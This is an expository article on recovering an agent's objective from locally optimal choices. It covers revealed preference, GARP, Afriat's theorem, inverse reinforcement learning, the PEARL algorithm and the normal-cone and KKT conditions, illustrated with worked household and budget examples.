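# Inferring an objective from locally optimal choices: what can and cannot be recovered

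## The problem: what the learner sees and what it wants to know

People often work out what someone wants from what that person does. Economists, engineers and AI researchers study a formal version of this problem, in which they use a record of an agent's choices to find the function that the agent was trying to maximise. The agent can be a shopper, a firm, a person steering a robot arm, or a process like natural selection, which has no wishes but produces outcomes much as a maximiser would. In the case with the least information, the observer (called "the learner" in machine learning) sees only the outcomes on which the agent settled. The learner does not know which other outcomes were possible, and it cannot assume that the agent found the best of them, only that no small change would have been an improvement.

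A neighbour sees a family's shopping bags come in every Saturday, so she knows roughly what they eat. She does not know how much money they have for food, which shops they can get to, or what was on the shelves. In several months she never sees any fish. The bags would look the same whether the family dislikes fish, finds it too expensive, or would have to cross town to reach the only fishmonger. They would also look the same if the parents settled into a routine of fishless dinners years ago and never tried another, or if they wrongly believe that the local shop doesn't sell fish.

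Wolf, Benaim and Galanti (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of the Set of Local Maxima*, state the problem in general form and give examples. An architect trades off floor area, access, parking and energy use while following rules about fire exits and the distance to the edge of the lot. A passer-by sees the finished houses, but not the legal designs that the architect rejected as worse or the illegal ones. Similarly, the gene variants that become common are viable and take few of the cell's resources to express, and the others are mostly missing from the sample.

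### Objectives, constraints and optima

Write *F* for the feasible set, meaning the outcomes open to the agent in a given situation. The limits that mark off *F* from everything else imaginable are the constraints: a budget, a closing time, a building code. The objective, or value function, is a function *V* that gives each outcome a number, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible. (Reinforcement learning uses "value function" for the total reward an agent can expect from some state onwards. That quantity is the state value, and it is a different thing.)

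An outcome *x\** in *F* is a global optimum if *V(x\*)* ≥ *V(x)* for every *x* in *F*. It is a local optimum if the inequality holds for every feasible *x* within some small distance of *x\**. Roboticists usually minimise a cost, so they reverse the inequality. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) call a robot's path locally optimal if no nearby path has a lower cost. They require only local optimality because the people who demonstrate a task to a robot are often not experts, and it is unreasonable to expect nearly the best possible path from them.

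Some made-up numbers for the household show how far apart the two kinds of optimum can be. Suppose that only the number of fish dinners per week matters, and that *V* looks like this:

| Fish dinners per week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| *V* squared | 25 | 9 | 16 | 49 | 36 | 4 |

If the family can afford four fish dinners, three is the global optimum, but zero is also a local optimum. A family that eats no fish and tries it once finds the week worse (3 against 5) and goes back to its old habits. It would have to go straight to three to discover that three is better. If the family can afford only two, then two is a local optimum as well, because one is worse and three is out of reach. The budget is now a binding constraint on a family eating two fish dinners, meaning that its choice is at the limit and would change if the limit moved.

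So a neighbour who sees no fish can conclude only that the family finds none at least as good as one, not that it prefers none to three.

The bottom row of the table holds the squares of the numbers above it. Squaring changes every value but keeps their order, so the family's local and global optima stay the same. Any relabelling that keeps the order is an increasing transformation (much of the literature says "monotonic transformation"). Ordinal information, meaning which outcome is better, survives every such relabelling. Cardinal information also includes how differences in value compare, which squaring does not preserve. In the middle row, the step from one fish dinner to none gains 2 points, and so does the step from none to three. In the bottom row, the same two steps gain 16 and 24.

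As Wolf and colleagues point out, a learner who sees only local maxima can never tell *V* from an increasing transformation of *V*, so the learner can recover at most how *V* ranks outcomes. For that reason, they don't try to learn *V*, but a function that takes two nearby outcomes and predicts which has the higher value. The learner may not recover even the full ranking. For example, a neighbour who always sees zero fish dinners never finds out how three compares with four.

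The data identify the objective if, given the learner's assumptions, unlimited data would leave only one candidate. If the remaining candidates differ only by changes of some kind, the objective is identified up to changes of that kind, as in "identified up to an increasing transformation". The candidates that explain the observed choices equally well make up the compatible set. Identification does not depend on sample size. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) treats estimating an agent's behaviour from a finite record and inferring its reward from that behaviour as separate tasks. The second can fail even when the behaviour is known perfectly.

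### Why choices alone settle nothing

Two short arguments show that without assumptions the compatible set contains everything.

First, a learner who knows nothing about the constraints cannot rule out any objective. Each choice *x* it sees could have been the only outcome in the feasible set *F*, and then *x* would be the best whatever *V* is. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) makes the same point about attention. One can always claim that a shopper picked an item because she ignored all the others, and then her pick carries no information about her preferences.

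The second argument concerns the objective. If *V* gives every outcome the same number, then every outcome in every feasible set is optimal, and again no choice could count as evidence against the hypothesis. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits any set of purchases. The equivalent in reward learning is a constant reward, for instance zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good.

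More data does not help with either, because both arguments apply to each observation separately. For example, a shopper could have had only one feasible item on every one of a thousand trips.

Ruling out trivial objectives takes a rather strong condition. Wolf and colleagues require each observed outcome to be strictly better than its feasible neighbours. This excludes a constant *V* if any observed outcome has a feasible neighbour, but it still allows a *V* that equals 1 at every observed outcome and 0 everywhere else, as long as no observed outcome is a feasible neighbour of another. Cao and colleagues describe a similar trivial solution for agents that act over time, which gives any positive reward to the action the agent took in each state and zero to every other action.

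Excluding implausible feasible sets has a similar problem. Masatlioglu and colleagues make the mild assumption that removing an item a shopper had not noticed does not change which items she notices. With enough variety in the menus, this assumption rules out some patterns of choice. But *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) observes that it permits any pattern of choices among three items, so an experiment with only a few options can hardly test it.

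Objectives that explain past choices equally well can predict different choices when circumstances change. If the neighbour sees fish exactly twice a week, the family may like two fish dinners best, whatever its budget, or it may have the preferences in the table and be able to afford only two. Both hypotheses fit every bag she has seen, but after a pay rise the first predicts two fish dinners and the second predicts three. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's critique of forecasting models: people's decision rules change when their environment changes, so a forecaster needs the rewards that people actually face, not just any rewards that reproduce their past behaviour. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of a firm with an unpopular product, which has the same problem. Customers may have looked at the product and disliked it, or they may never have noticed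 it. The firm can't tell which from its sales figures, and the two cases need different remedies.

### Four unknowns

Each story about the missing fish changed one of four things: what the family values, what it can get, how well it searches, and what it believes. Every method for inferring an objective requires an assumption about each of the four, even if the assumption is only that the factor can safely be ignored.

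Consumer theory usually assumes an objective in which more is better. This assumption alone rules out some combinations of purchases, and Afriat's theorem (1967) gives the exact condition that the possible ones satisfy. Other methods assume that *V* is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights are unknown.

Assumptions about the constraints vary more. In the standard economic set-up, the learner sees both prices and purchases, so it can compute what else the shopper could have afforded. Chou and colleagues treat some constraints as unknown but assume they stay the same from task to task. For example, a drone crossing a city may have a different destination each time, but the buildings don't move. Wolf and colleagues assume the least about the constraints, and try to learn the feasible set from the same outcomes they use to learn the objective.

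The assumption people most easily forget they are making is about how well the agent optimises. Economists usually assume that a shopper chose the best basket they could afford. A learner who allows for local optima learns less from each observation, as the fish example showed. A learner who allows for outright mistakes needs a model of those mistakes. A formal impossibility result shows that the learner cannot get this model from behaviour alone, because behaviour does not separate what an agent wants from how badly the agent pursues it.

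Beliefs are easy to confuse with constraints, since both shrink the set from which the agent picks. Masatlioglu and colleagues use the example of someone who looks only at the first page of search results and takes the best item there. Her favourite may be on page two. It was still available to her, so an observer who knows the full list of results will wrongly conclude that she likes it less than the item she took. The learner therefore has to know both the true feasible set and what the agent thought it was.

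### Where the question came from

Paul Samuelson formulated the economic version of the question in 1938. He wanted a theory of demand that didn't rely on utility as a psychological quantity, so he started from choices. If a shopper takes *x* when *y* was also available, *x* is revealed preferred to *y*. Economists still call this approach revealed preference.

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching a controller that is optimal for some quadratic cost can recover the coefficients of that cost. Cao and colleagues trace the problem from there back to economics in the 1970s, where it was studied first for choices with immediate outcomes and then for choices spread over time, such as a firm's hiring. Operations researchers and roboticists now use the term "inverse optimisation" for looking for the unknown parts of an optimisation problem by studying its solutions.

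Stuart Russell pointed out in 1998 that the problem of recovering a reward from behaviour has no unique answer. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which supplied methods for the machine-learning version of the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward behind good behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for good behaviour given a reward. Ng and Russell first characterised all the rewards under which a given way of behaving is optimal. They then gave three algorithms for choosing among those rewards, the third for the realistic case in which the learner has only a finite set of observed trajectories. They identified degeneracy, the problem that many rewards fit, as a key issue in every case. Wolf and colleagues say explicitly that their own problem is not inverse reinforcement learning, because it involves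 only finished outcomes, without actions or policies.

Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people want, came to the question because it is so hard to write down what people want. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving as its example. To specify good driving by hand, a programmer would have to list everything that matters, such as red lights, pavements and pedestrians, and weigh them against each other. Inferring the reward from the behaviour of people who already drive well looks easier.

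The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most extreme version of this idea, which is to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function that covers what humans care about, and to have an AI system maximise it. The purpose is to let the system do better than the people it learned from, whereas imitation at best matches human performance. This makes ambiguity a more serious problem. Any reward that reproduces human behaviour is good enough for a system that only copies people, but a system that maximises the learned function will reach outcomes that people never reached, and the rewards compatible with human behaviour can differ greatly in how they value those outcomes.

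The essay assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in arbitrary simulated worlds with false memories and observe what they do, so its question is strictly one of identification. Even so, its author says in the discussion underneath that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim, in large part because a system can outdo people only if it has a good model of their mistakes. One commenter doubts that there is a single function to find, because someone with different life experiences would end up with different values. Observations from many simulated lives may therefore not be observations of one *V*. Unlimited data doesn't resolve this problem and arguably makes it worse.

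### What each case allows

How much a learner can recover depends mainly on whether it knows the constraints, whether the agent's choices are best overall or only best nearby, and whether each choice stands alone or leads to further choices. Sequences of choices add an ambiguity, because a reward function can add a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtract it when the agent leaves, without changing the best behaviour (potential shaping). The limits below assume plentiful data and the modelling assumptions of the work named in the last column.

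| Constraints | Quality of the choice | One choice or a sequence | The most a learner can recover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Globally best | One | A ranking of outcomes, with gaps where the agent never had to choose between them | Dziewulski and colleagues |
| Known | Locally best | One | The directions in which the objective may rise at the chosen outcome, all of them blocked by binding constraints | Chou and colleagues, on earlier control research |
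| Known, but the agent overlooks some options | Best of those noticed | One | Some pairwise preferences, from cases where removing an unchosen option changes the choice | Masatlioglu and colleagues |
| Unknown | Locally best | One | A ranking of nearby outcomes and an estimate of the feasible set, each dependent on the other | Wolf and colleagues |
| Partly unknown, the same in every task | Locally best | A sequence, planned as a whole | Regions that are safe, or unsafe, under every compatible constraint, and in some cases missing parameters of the cost | Chou and colleagues |
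| Known | Globally best, apart from deliberate randomness | A sequence | The reward up to one free number per state; up to a single constant if the learner sees the agent in sufficiently different environments | Cao and colleagues |

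## Known options and globally best choices: revealed preference

Inferring an objective is easiest when the learner knows every option the agent had and can assume that the agent chose the best one. Economists who study shoppers usually work in this setting, with a record of both prices and purchases.

### Direct and indirect revealed preference

Economists describe a purchase as a bundle, a list of the quantities bought of each good. Suppose that on Monday the first good costs 1 and the second costs 2, and the agent spends 8 on the bundle (4,2), four units of the first good and two of the second. On Tuesday the prices are (2,1), and it spends 5 on the bundle (1,3).

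A bundle *x* is directly revealed preferred to *y* if the agent bought *x* when *y* cost no more. If *y* cost strictly less and more is better, the preference is strict, because the agent could have bought *y* and spent the difference on something extra. On Monday the agent bought (4,2) when (1,3) would have cost less, only 7, so (4,2) is strictly better than (1,3). Tuesday's purchase does not bear on that comparison, because (4,2) would have cost 10 that day, twice what the agent spent.

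Some comparisons can be inferred only by combining choices. On Monday, the agent could not afford (0,5), which cost 10. On Tuesday it cost exactly 5, which the agent could afford, but the agent bought (1,3) instead. So (1,3) is at least as good as (0,5), and since (4,2) is better than (1,3), (4,2) is also better than (0,5). This preference is indirectly revealed, because the agent never turned down (0,5) in favour of (4,2).

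The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, directly or through a chain, then *y* is never directly and strictly revealed preferred to *x*. Any agent that maximises an increasing objective satisfies GARP, because the first preference implies that *x* has at least as high a value as *y*, while the second would imply that *y* has a higher value than *x*. A computer can check GARP by treating purchases as points and direct preferences as arrows between them. The number of steps needed to find every chain grows with the cube of the number of purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues note that with only two goods, comparing the purchases in pairs is enough.

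The example fails the test if Tuesday's prices are (1,4) and the agent still buys (1,3). That bundle now costs 13, while (4,2) would have cost 12. On Monday, the agent bought (4,2) even though (1,3) cost less. An increasing objective that explained both choices would have to rank each bundle strictly above the other, so no such objective exists. Economists also have indices that measure how far a record is from being consistent, which matter once agents make mistakes.

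### Afriat's theorem

A maximiser always passes the GARP test. Afriat's theorem supplies the surprising converse, that any agent who passes could be a maximiser. For a finite list of prices and purchases, these statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. Some preference explains them under which every bundle has a strictly better one arbitrarily close by.
3. There are numbers *uᵢ* and strictly positive numbers *λᵢ*, one of each per purchase, such that for every pair of purchases *i* and *j*

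   uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing objective explains them.

In the inequality, *xᵢ* is the bundle the agent bought on occasion *i*, *pᵢ* is the list of prices on that occasion, and *uᵢ* is the value the objective gives to *xᵢ*. The product *pᵢ*·(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*) is how much more *xⱼ* would have cost than *xᵢ* on occasion *i*, and it is negative if *xⱼ* was cheaper. The multiplier *λᵢ* converts money into value. Lahaie's *Kernel Methods for Revealed Preference Analysis* interprets *λᵢ* as the marginal utility of wealth, the extra value the agent would have got from a little more money.

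Lahaie also explains where the inequality comes from. If the objective *V* is concave, the best affordable bundle, *xᵢ*, also maximises *V* minus a charge of *λᵢ* per unit of money spent. Bundle *xⱼ* therefore does no better than *xᵢ* once the charge is included, and rearranging gives the inequality.

For the Monday and Tuesday purchases at the original prices, there are two inequalities:

- *u₂* ≤ *u₁* + *λ₁*(7 − 8), so Monday's bundle must be worth at least *λ₁* more than Tuesday's.
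- *u₁* ≤ *u₂* + *λ₂*(10 − 5), so it can be worth at most 5*λ₂* more.

The values *u* = (1,0) with multipliers *λ* = (1,1) satisfy both inequalities, and so do *u* = (100,0) with *λ* = (1,20). The learner doesn't observe the multipliers, so any positive gap between the values of the two bundles fits the choices, and the learner can infer only their order. If Tuesday's prices are changed to (1,4), the lower inequality becomes *u₁* ≤ *u₂* − *λ₂*. Adding it to the upper one gives 0 ≤ −*λ₁* − *λ₂*, which is impossible for positive multipliers.

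Once a learner has the numbers, it can build an objective *V* by setting *V*(*x*) to the smallest of the values *uᵢ* + *λᵢ pᵢ*·(*x* − *xᵢ*) over all purchases *i*. The inequalities guarantee that *V*(*xᵢ*) equals *uᵢ*. Any bundle *y* that was affordable on occasion *i* cost no more than *xᵢ*, so the term for *i* is at most *uᵢ*, and so is *V*(*y*). The function therefore explains the data, since no affordable bundle scores higher than the one chosen.

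The proof by Dziewulski and colleagues also shows how to find the numbers. The method starts with the purchases that no other purchase beats, gives each a value of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and works downwards, setting each value low enough and each multiplier high enough to satisfy the inequalities. In the example, this gives *u* = (0,−1) and *λ* = (1,1), which is the solution with values (1,0) after subtracting 1 from each value.

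### What the theorem hides

By Afriat's theorem, every consistent record can be explained by a concave objective. This is convenient for computation, but it can be mistaken for evidence that the true objective is concave. No finite record of purchases at ordinary prices can show that it is not. Lahaie gives the geometric reason. If *V* has a dent, the agent never buys a bundle inside it, because a straight budget line cannot touch the objective there. A learner can therefore recover at most *V* with its dents filled in.

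The concave shape that Afriat's construction fills in affects predictions. On an ordinary budget, every local optimum of a concave objective is also a global one. A learner who fits Afriat's function to a household's shopping therefore assumes that the household can never get stuck in a routine that is only locally best, like the fishless one, and no consistent record of purchases can show that this assumption is wrong.

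Choice data can, by contrast, show that the objective isn't smooth. If the agent buys the same bundle, containing some of every good, at two different price ratios, the level set through that bundle has a kink there. The choices may still satisfy GARP, but no differentiable objective fits them. This matters for any method that uses the objective's gradient.

The theorem also relies on goods being divisible into any quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example where goods come only in whole units. An agent with 3 to spend buys one unit of the first good at prices (3,2) and one unit of the second at prices (2,3). Each time the other good was cheaper, so the record violates GARP. Yet an agent that likes the two goods equally could behave this way, because the 1 left over from buying the cheaper good would not have bought anything. The problem disappears if the agent can spend the leftover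 money on some finely divisible good, even one that the learner never observes.

Stronger assumptions about the objective make the test harder to pass. Suppose the two goods are payments in two equally likely states, and the agent buys (1,0) at prices (2,1). A single purchase cannot violate GARP. But the agent could have bought (0,2) for the same money, which gives an equal chance of twice the prize, so no objective that favours better odds of more money explains the choice. GARP has a version for orderings of this kind, which replaces "more of the goods" with "better according to the ordering".

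### What a finite record leaves open

The two solutions to the example disagree about more than the size of a gap. Writing a bundle as (*a*,*b*), the solution with values (1,0) gives the objective min(*a* + 2*b* − 7, 2*a* + *b* − 5). The solution with values (100,0) gives min(*a* + 2*b* + 92, 40*a* + 20*b* − 100). They assign these values to four bundles:

| Bundle | *V* built from *u* = (1,0) | *V* built from *u* = (100,0) |
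|---|---|---|
| (4,2), bought on Monday | 1 | 100 |
| (1,3), bought on Tuesday | 0 | 0 |
| (0,5), never bought | 0 | 0 |
| (6,0), never bought | −1 | 98 |

The functions in both columns explain both purchases, but one ranks (6,0) above (1,3) and the other ranks it below. The agent could afford (6,0) on Monday, when it bought something else, but not on Tuesday. Neither day's choice compares (6,0) with (1,3), so a learner who reports only one of these functions is assuming an order that the data don't determine.

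The alternative is to report bounds. According to *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021), economists since Hal Varian's work in 1982 have mostly treated recovery as bounding the set of preferences that fit. For instance, the two purchases divide the other bundles into three groups by how they compare with (1,3). Monday's bundle (4,2) is certainly better, and so is anything with more of both goods than either purchase. Anything that cost 5 or less on Tuesday is certainly no better. The rest, including (6,0), could be better or worse, and purchases at new prices would shrink that group.

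Assuming that the objective is concave also narrows the possible rankings. The bundle (2.5,2.5) lies halfway between the two purchases, so its value under a concave objective must be at least that of (1,3), the worse of the two. Under an increasing objective that is not concave, its value could be lower, and the objective could still explain both days' purchases. A finite record of purchases cannot reveal a failure of concavity, so this tighter bound comes entirely from the assumption.

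### When growing data pin down the preference

Even an infinite record of purchases is not guaranteed to close the open region if the only requirement is consistency. Philip Reny proved in 2015 that GARP remains the exact test for an increasing objective when the record is infinite, but the objective need no longer be continuous or concave. In an example that Dziewulski and colleagues adapt from Reny, the agent buys (1,0) at prices (1,1). Then, at prices (1,2) and with slowly rising budgets, it buys a sequence of bundles that approach (0,1). Each is better than the one before, and all are better than (1,0). Yet (0,1) itself was affordable when the agent bought (1,0), so it cannot be better than (1,0). Any objective that fits must therefore rise along the sequence and drop at (0,1). Infinite data can thus refute continuity, and in other examples concavity, which finite data never can.

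To identify a single preference as observations accumulate, the learner must restrict the preferences it considers. For purchases on ordinary budgets, Andreu Mas-Colell gave sufficient conditions in 1978. The main one limits how sharply purchases may respond to income, and the other is a technical condition at the boundary. Under these conditions, if the observed budgets are varied enough, any sequence of preferences that explains more and more of the observed purchases converges to the preference behind the agent's whole demand function. Recovering a preference from a complete demand function is a separate problem with its own methods.

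Chambers and colleagues prove a similar result for experiments in which an agent picks one option from each of a series of pairs. The options can be lotteries, streams of income or almost anything else. Picking *x* over *y* shows only that *x* is at least as good, since the agent may have been indifferent. Besides a mild technical condition on the space of options, they assume two things:

- **Enough questions.** The options in the experiment come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the experimenter eventually asks about every pair of those it uses.
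- **A restricted class of preferences.** Every preference in the class is "locally strict": whenever *x* is at least as good as *y*, there are options near *x* and *y* for which the preference is strict. The class must also be closed, meaning that a sequence of preferences in it cannot converge to one outside it.

If at every stage some preference in the class explains all the choices so far, then the learner can pick any such preference at each stage and its picks will converge to the same limit. This is mainly because of local strictness, which rules out regions of indifference, where any choice would fit the preference. Two different preferences in the class must therefore eventually lead to different choices.

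The result fails if the class is not closed. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the agent prefers larger numbers, and the experiment never offers exactly 0. A rival objective could equal 1 at 0, fall steeply to 0 at some tiny number, and then climb back to 1. This rival explains every choice as long as the dip lies below every number offered so far. When the experimenter offers a smaller number, the learner can move the dip lower still. The rivals never converge to the truth, because each of them ranks 0 equal to the best option. In effect, the learner can always add a peak between the points it has tested, and Chambers and colleagues show that this works in general. Whatever the agent's true preference, some sequence of locally strict preferences explains all the data and approaches complete indifference.

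Limits on the objective's steepness can prevent this. In one application, the agent chooses between streams of consumption over several dates. The value of an extra unit of consumption lies between two fixed positive numbers, and the discount factors stay above some minimum. No objective in that class can have a narrow dip, so the convergence result holds.

They also allow the agent to make mistakes. If the experimenter draws the pairs at random, and the agent picks its preferred option more than half the time, the learner can choose the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. This estimate converges in probability to the agent's true preference, and the learner needn't know how likely mistakes are. The result assumes that random pairs almost never leave the agent indifferent.

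How quickly it converges depends on the class. If the class can produce only a limited variety of choice patterns (technically, if its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is finite), the learner needs at most on the order of ln(1/*δ*)/*r*² questions. Here *δ* is the risk of failure the learner accepts, and *r* is the least amount by which an unacceptably wrong preference does worse at matching the agent's answers. For richer classes there may be no such guarantee. Lahaie cites a result by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that if the learner assumes only that the objective is increasing and concave, no finite number of observed purchases guarantees accurate predictions of demand.

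A learner who has recovered the preference still has to choose numbers to represent it, and can choose badly. If *V* represents the exact ranking and the learner takes *V*/*k* as its *k*-th estimate of the objective, every estimate ranks the options correctly, but the sequence shrinks to a constant function, which ranks all options equally. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) use a 1977 theorem of Mas-Colell's to show that one can assign an objective to every continuous preference so that when the preferences converge, so do the objectives. But there is probably no simple recipe for this assignment, and it won't usually produce the quantities economists want, such as beliefs and attitudes to risk. They also prove that, for choices between uncertain payments, those quantities can be recovered whenever the preference can. The key assumption is that an option is better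 if it pays more in every state of the world.

### PEARL: revealed preference as machine learning

Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning have much the same goal, but *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that economists have seldom used inverse reinforcement learning methods in revealed preference analysis. Some work in inverse reinforcement learning does use revealed preference methods. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the learner first tests whether the agent is maximising anything and only then estimates the set of objectives that would explain its behaviour. Traditional inverse reinforcement learning assumes, without testing, that the agent is maximising something.

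Grześkiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, combines the two fields in an algorithm for consumer data called PEARL (Preference Extraction and Reward Learning). The purpose is to predict how purchases would respond to new prices, for example after a tax or a tariff. PEARL checks the record for GARP and, if necessary, scales the bundles down until they pass. It then repeats a loop:

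1. Take the current guess at the objective. For each purchase, find the cheapest bundle that this objective rates at least as highly as the one the shopper bought.
2. Compare the cost of that bundle with what the shopper actually spent.
3. Adjust the objective's parameters to shrink the difference.

The difference is zero under the right objective, because a shopper who could have got the same value for less would have had money left over for something better. The comparison also rules out the constant objective, which would otherwise fit any record. If all bundles were equally good, buying nothing would be the cheapest way to get the same value, so the difference would be the shopper's entire budget.

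The user has to choose a form for the objective, and Grześkiewicz tries two. The first is the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard textbook form that raises each quantity to a power and multiplies the results. The second is a neural network built so that its output is always concave and increasing in the quantities.

All the reported results come from simulated shoppers with Cobb–Douglas objectives, prices between 1 and 10, and incomes between 50 and 150. With two goods and 160 purchases, the Cobb–Douglas version recovered the true exponents, 0.4 and 0.6. The neural network, which learned the shape of the level sets from the data, predicted new purchases with an average error of 0.009 units. Concavity was essential to this accuracy, as the same procedure with ordinary neural networks gave errors of 15 and 24.

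Grześkiewicz also compared PEARL with seven standard machine-learning methods that predict purchases directly from prices and incomes. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the best of the seven in every setting. Some simulations added random errors to the purchases. In others, the same random shocks moved both prices and tastes, which makes it hard to tell a response to prices from a change in preferences. The table gives the average prediction errors, where lower is better.

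| Simulated data | Goods | XGBoost | PEARL, neural network | PEARL, Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2 | 1.984 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| No noise | 5 | 0.291 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| No noise | 10 | 0.299 | 0.052 | 0.027 |
| Random errors in purchases | 2 | 1.857 | 0.238 | 1.679 |
| Random errors in purchases | 5 | 2.107 | 0.830 | 2.664 |
| Prices and tastes move together | 2 | 3.234 | 2.197 | 2.018 |
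| Prices and tastes move together | 5 | 3.846 | 3.065 | 4.530 |

PEARL's noise-free results are very good, but the test favours it. The simulated shoppers maximise a smooth, concave objective on a known budget, which PEARL assumes and its rivals have to learn. PEARL's advantage narrows a lot when prices and tastes move together. With five goods and noise of either kind, the Cobb–Douglas version does worse than XGBoost, even though it starts from the correct formula. PEARL also assumes that tastes stay fixed and that all the purchases come from one shopper or from identical shoppers. Grześkiewicz names both assumptions as limitations.

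### Known budgets that are not straight

Many real budgets bend. Electricity often gets more expensive per unit as a household uses more, and bulk buyers get discounts. Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli showed in 2009 that most of Afriat's theorem survives. Let *gᵢ*(*x*) be the total cost of bundle *x* on occasion *i*, where *gᵢ* can be any continuous function that increases with the quantities. GARP keeps its definition, and the inequalities become

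uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ (gᵢ(xⱼ) − gᵢ(xᵢ)).

GARP is still the exact test for a continuous, strictly increasing objective. The function *gᵢ* need not involve money, so the result also covers limits on resources such as time or storage space, if the learner knows those limits. Forges and Minelli also extended Mas-Colell's convergence result to such budgets.

When budgets are nonlinear, though, choices can satisfy GARP and still rule out every concave objective, which cannot happen with linear budgets. Suppose that at prices (1,1), with 4 to spend, an agent buys (4,0) once and (0,4) another time. It then faces a rising tariff under which *a* units of one good and *b* of the other cost *a*² + *b*², and with 9 to spend it buys (3,0). Both earlier purchases must be strictly better than (3,0), which would have cost only 3 at the time. And (3,0) must be strictly better than (2,2), which costs 8 under the tariff.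 But (2,2) lies halfway between (4,0) and (0,4), so a concave objective would have to rank it above (3,0). No concave objective fits these choices, although they satisfy GARP and the increasing objective *a*³ + *b*³ explains all three.

A concave objective is still guaranteed if every cost function is concave, as with bulk discounts. Dziewulski and colleagues trace a version of this result to Rosa Matzkin's 1991 work.

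Prediction also becomes harder, because Afriat's construction builds the objective out of the observed cost functions, and Lahaie points out that a complicated tariff may have nothing to do with the agent's tastes. The fitted objective can then fit every observed purchase and still be badly wrong about other bundles. Lahaie instead fits functions chosen for their own simplicity, with a penalty on complexity. In Lahaie's experiments, this method could predict better than Afriat's construction even with less information about prices.

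If the objective may have dents, it also matters whether the agent found the best bundle. Suppose an agent under the same tariff has the objective *a*³ + 2*b*³. It could settle on (3,0), which is worth 27, because every small affordable change lowers the value. The best affordable bundle is (0,3), which costs the same and is worth 54. A learner who assumes that every choice is a global optimum would wrongly conclude that the agent likes (3,0) at least as much as (0,3).

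## What one locally best outcome shows when the constraints are known

The agent that bought (3,0) under the rising tariff had not found its best bundle, but no small affordable change would have been an improvement. A learner who knows the tariff knows which small changes were affordable, so it can infer that the agent did not prefer any of those nearby bundles to (3,0).

### The normal-cone rule

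Suppose that *V* is smooth. Its gradient, ∇*V*, is an arrow made up of *V*'s slopes in each coordinate. The arrow points in the direction in which *V* rises fastest, and its length is the steepness. A small step in a direction *d* changes *V* roughly in proportion to the product ∇*V*·*d*. At a local maximum *x\** no feasible step can raise *V*, so

∇V(x\*)·d ≤ 0 for every direction d in which the agent could move.

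The arrows that satisfy this inequality point straight out of the feasible set and make up its normal cone at *x\**. At a local maximum, the gradient of *V* lies in this cone, so unless the gradient is zero, the constraints block the direction in which *V* rises fastest. How much the learner can infer from this depends on where the outcome lies.

If no constraint binds, the agent could have moved in any direction, so the gradient at the chosen point must be zero. Otherwise, some small move would have improved the outcome. The learner then knows the gradient at that point but nothing about trade-offs. For example, if someone sets a thermostat to 21 degrees when it ranges from 10 to 30, we learn that 21 is a local peak, but we can't tell from this whether 19 would be worse than 23.

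If the outcome lies on a smooth part of the boundary where one constraint binds, the gradient must either point straight out, at right angles to the boundary, or be zero. The learner cannot tell how long it is. For a shopper who spends a fixed budget and buys some of every good, the gradient is proportional to the prices. In an example from *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015), an agent wants *x* as close as possible to a target between 0 and 2, but *x* cannot go above 1. If the learner sees *x* = 1, the target could be anything from 1 to 2.

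At a corner, where several constraints bind, the normal cone contains a range of directions. The bundle (3,0) is a corner because the agent has spent its budget and cannot buy a negative amount of the second good. The outward directions there are (1,0), (0,−1) and everything in between. The learner can conclude that *V* does not fall as the first quantity grows and does not rise as the second one does. The agent's objective, *a*³ + 2*b*³, has the gradient (27,0) at that point, which lies on the edge of the cone. A very small amount of the second good adds almost nothing to *V*, although three units add 54. A learner who also assumes that more is never worse can rule out a negative slope in the second good, which leaves only the direction (1,0).

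Conversely, a gradient in the normal cone does not prove that the outcome is a local maximum. For example, the gradient is also zero at the bottom of a valley, and the zero vector is always in the normal cone. If *V* is concave and the feasible set is convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), such a gradient does prove it, and the outcome is also a global maximum.

### Multipliers and a two-corner example

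Constraints usually come as a list of inequalities, *gᵢ*(*x*) ≤ 0. For such a list, the normal-cone rule becomes the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Apart from some badly behaved sets of constraints, every local maximum *x\** has a number *λᵢ* for each constraint, called its multiplier, such that:

- *gᵢ*(*x\**) ≤ 0, so the outcome is feasible;
- *λᵢ* ≥ 0;
- *λᵢ gᵢ*(*x\**) = 0, so a constraint that doesn't bind has a multiplier of zero;
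- ∇*V*(*x\**) = Σ *λᵢ* ∇*gᵢ*(*x\**), so the gradient is a sum of the outward directions of the binding constraints, each scaled by its multiplier.

The *λᵢ* in Afriat's theorem is the multiplier on the budget. A constraint's multiplier is roughly how much *V* would increase if the agent had one more unit of whatever the constraint limits.

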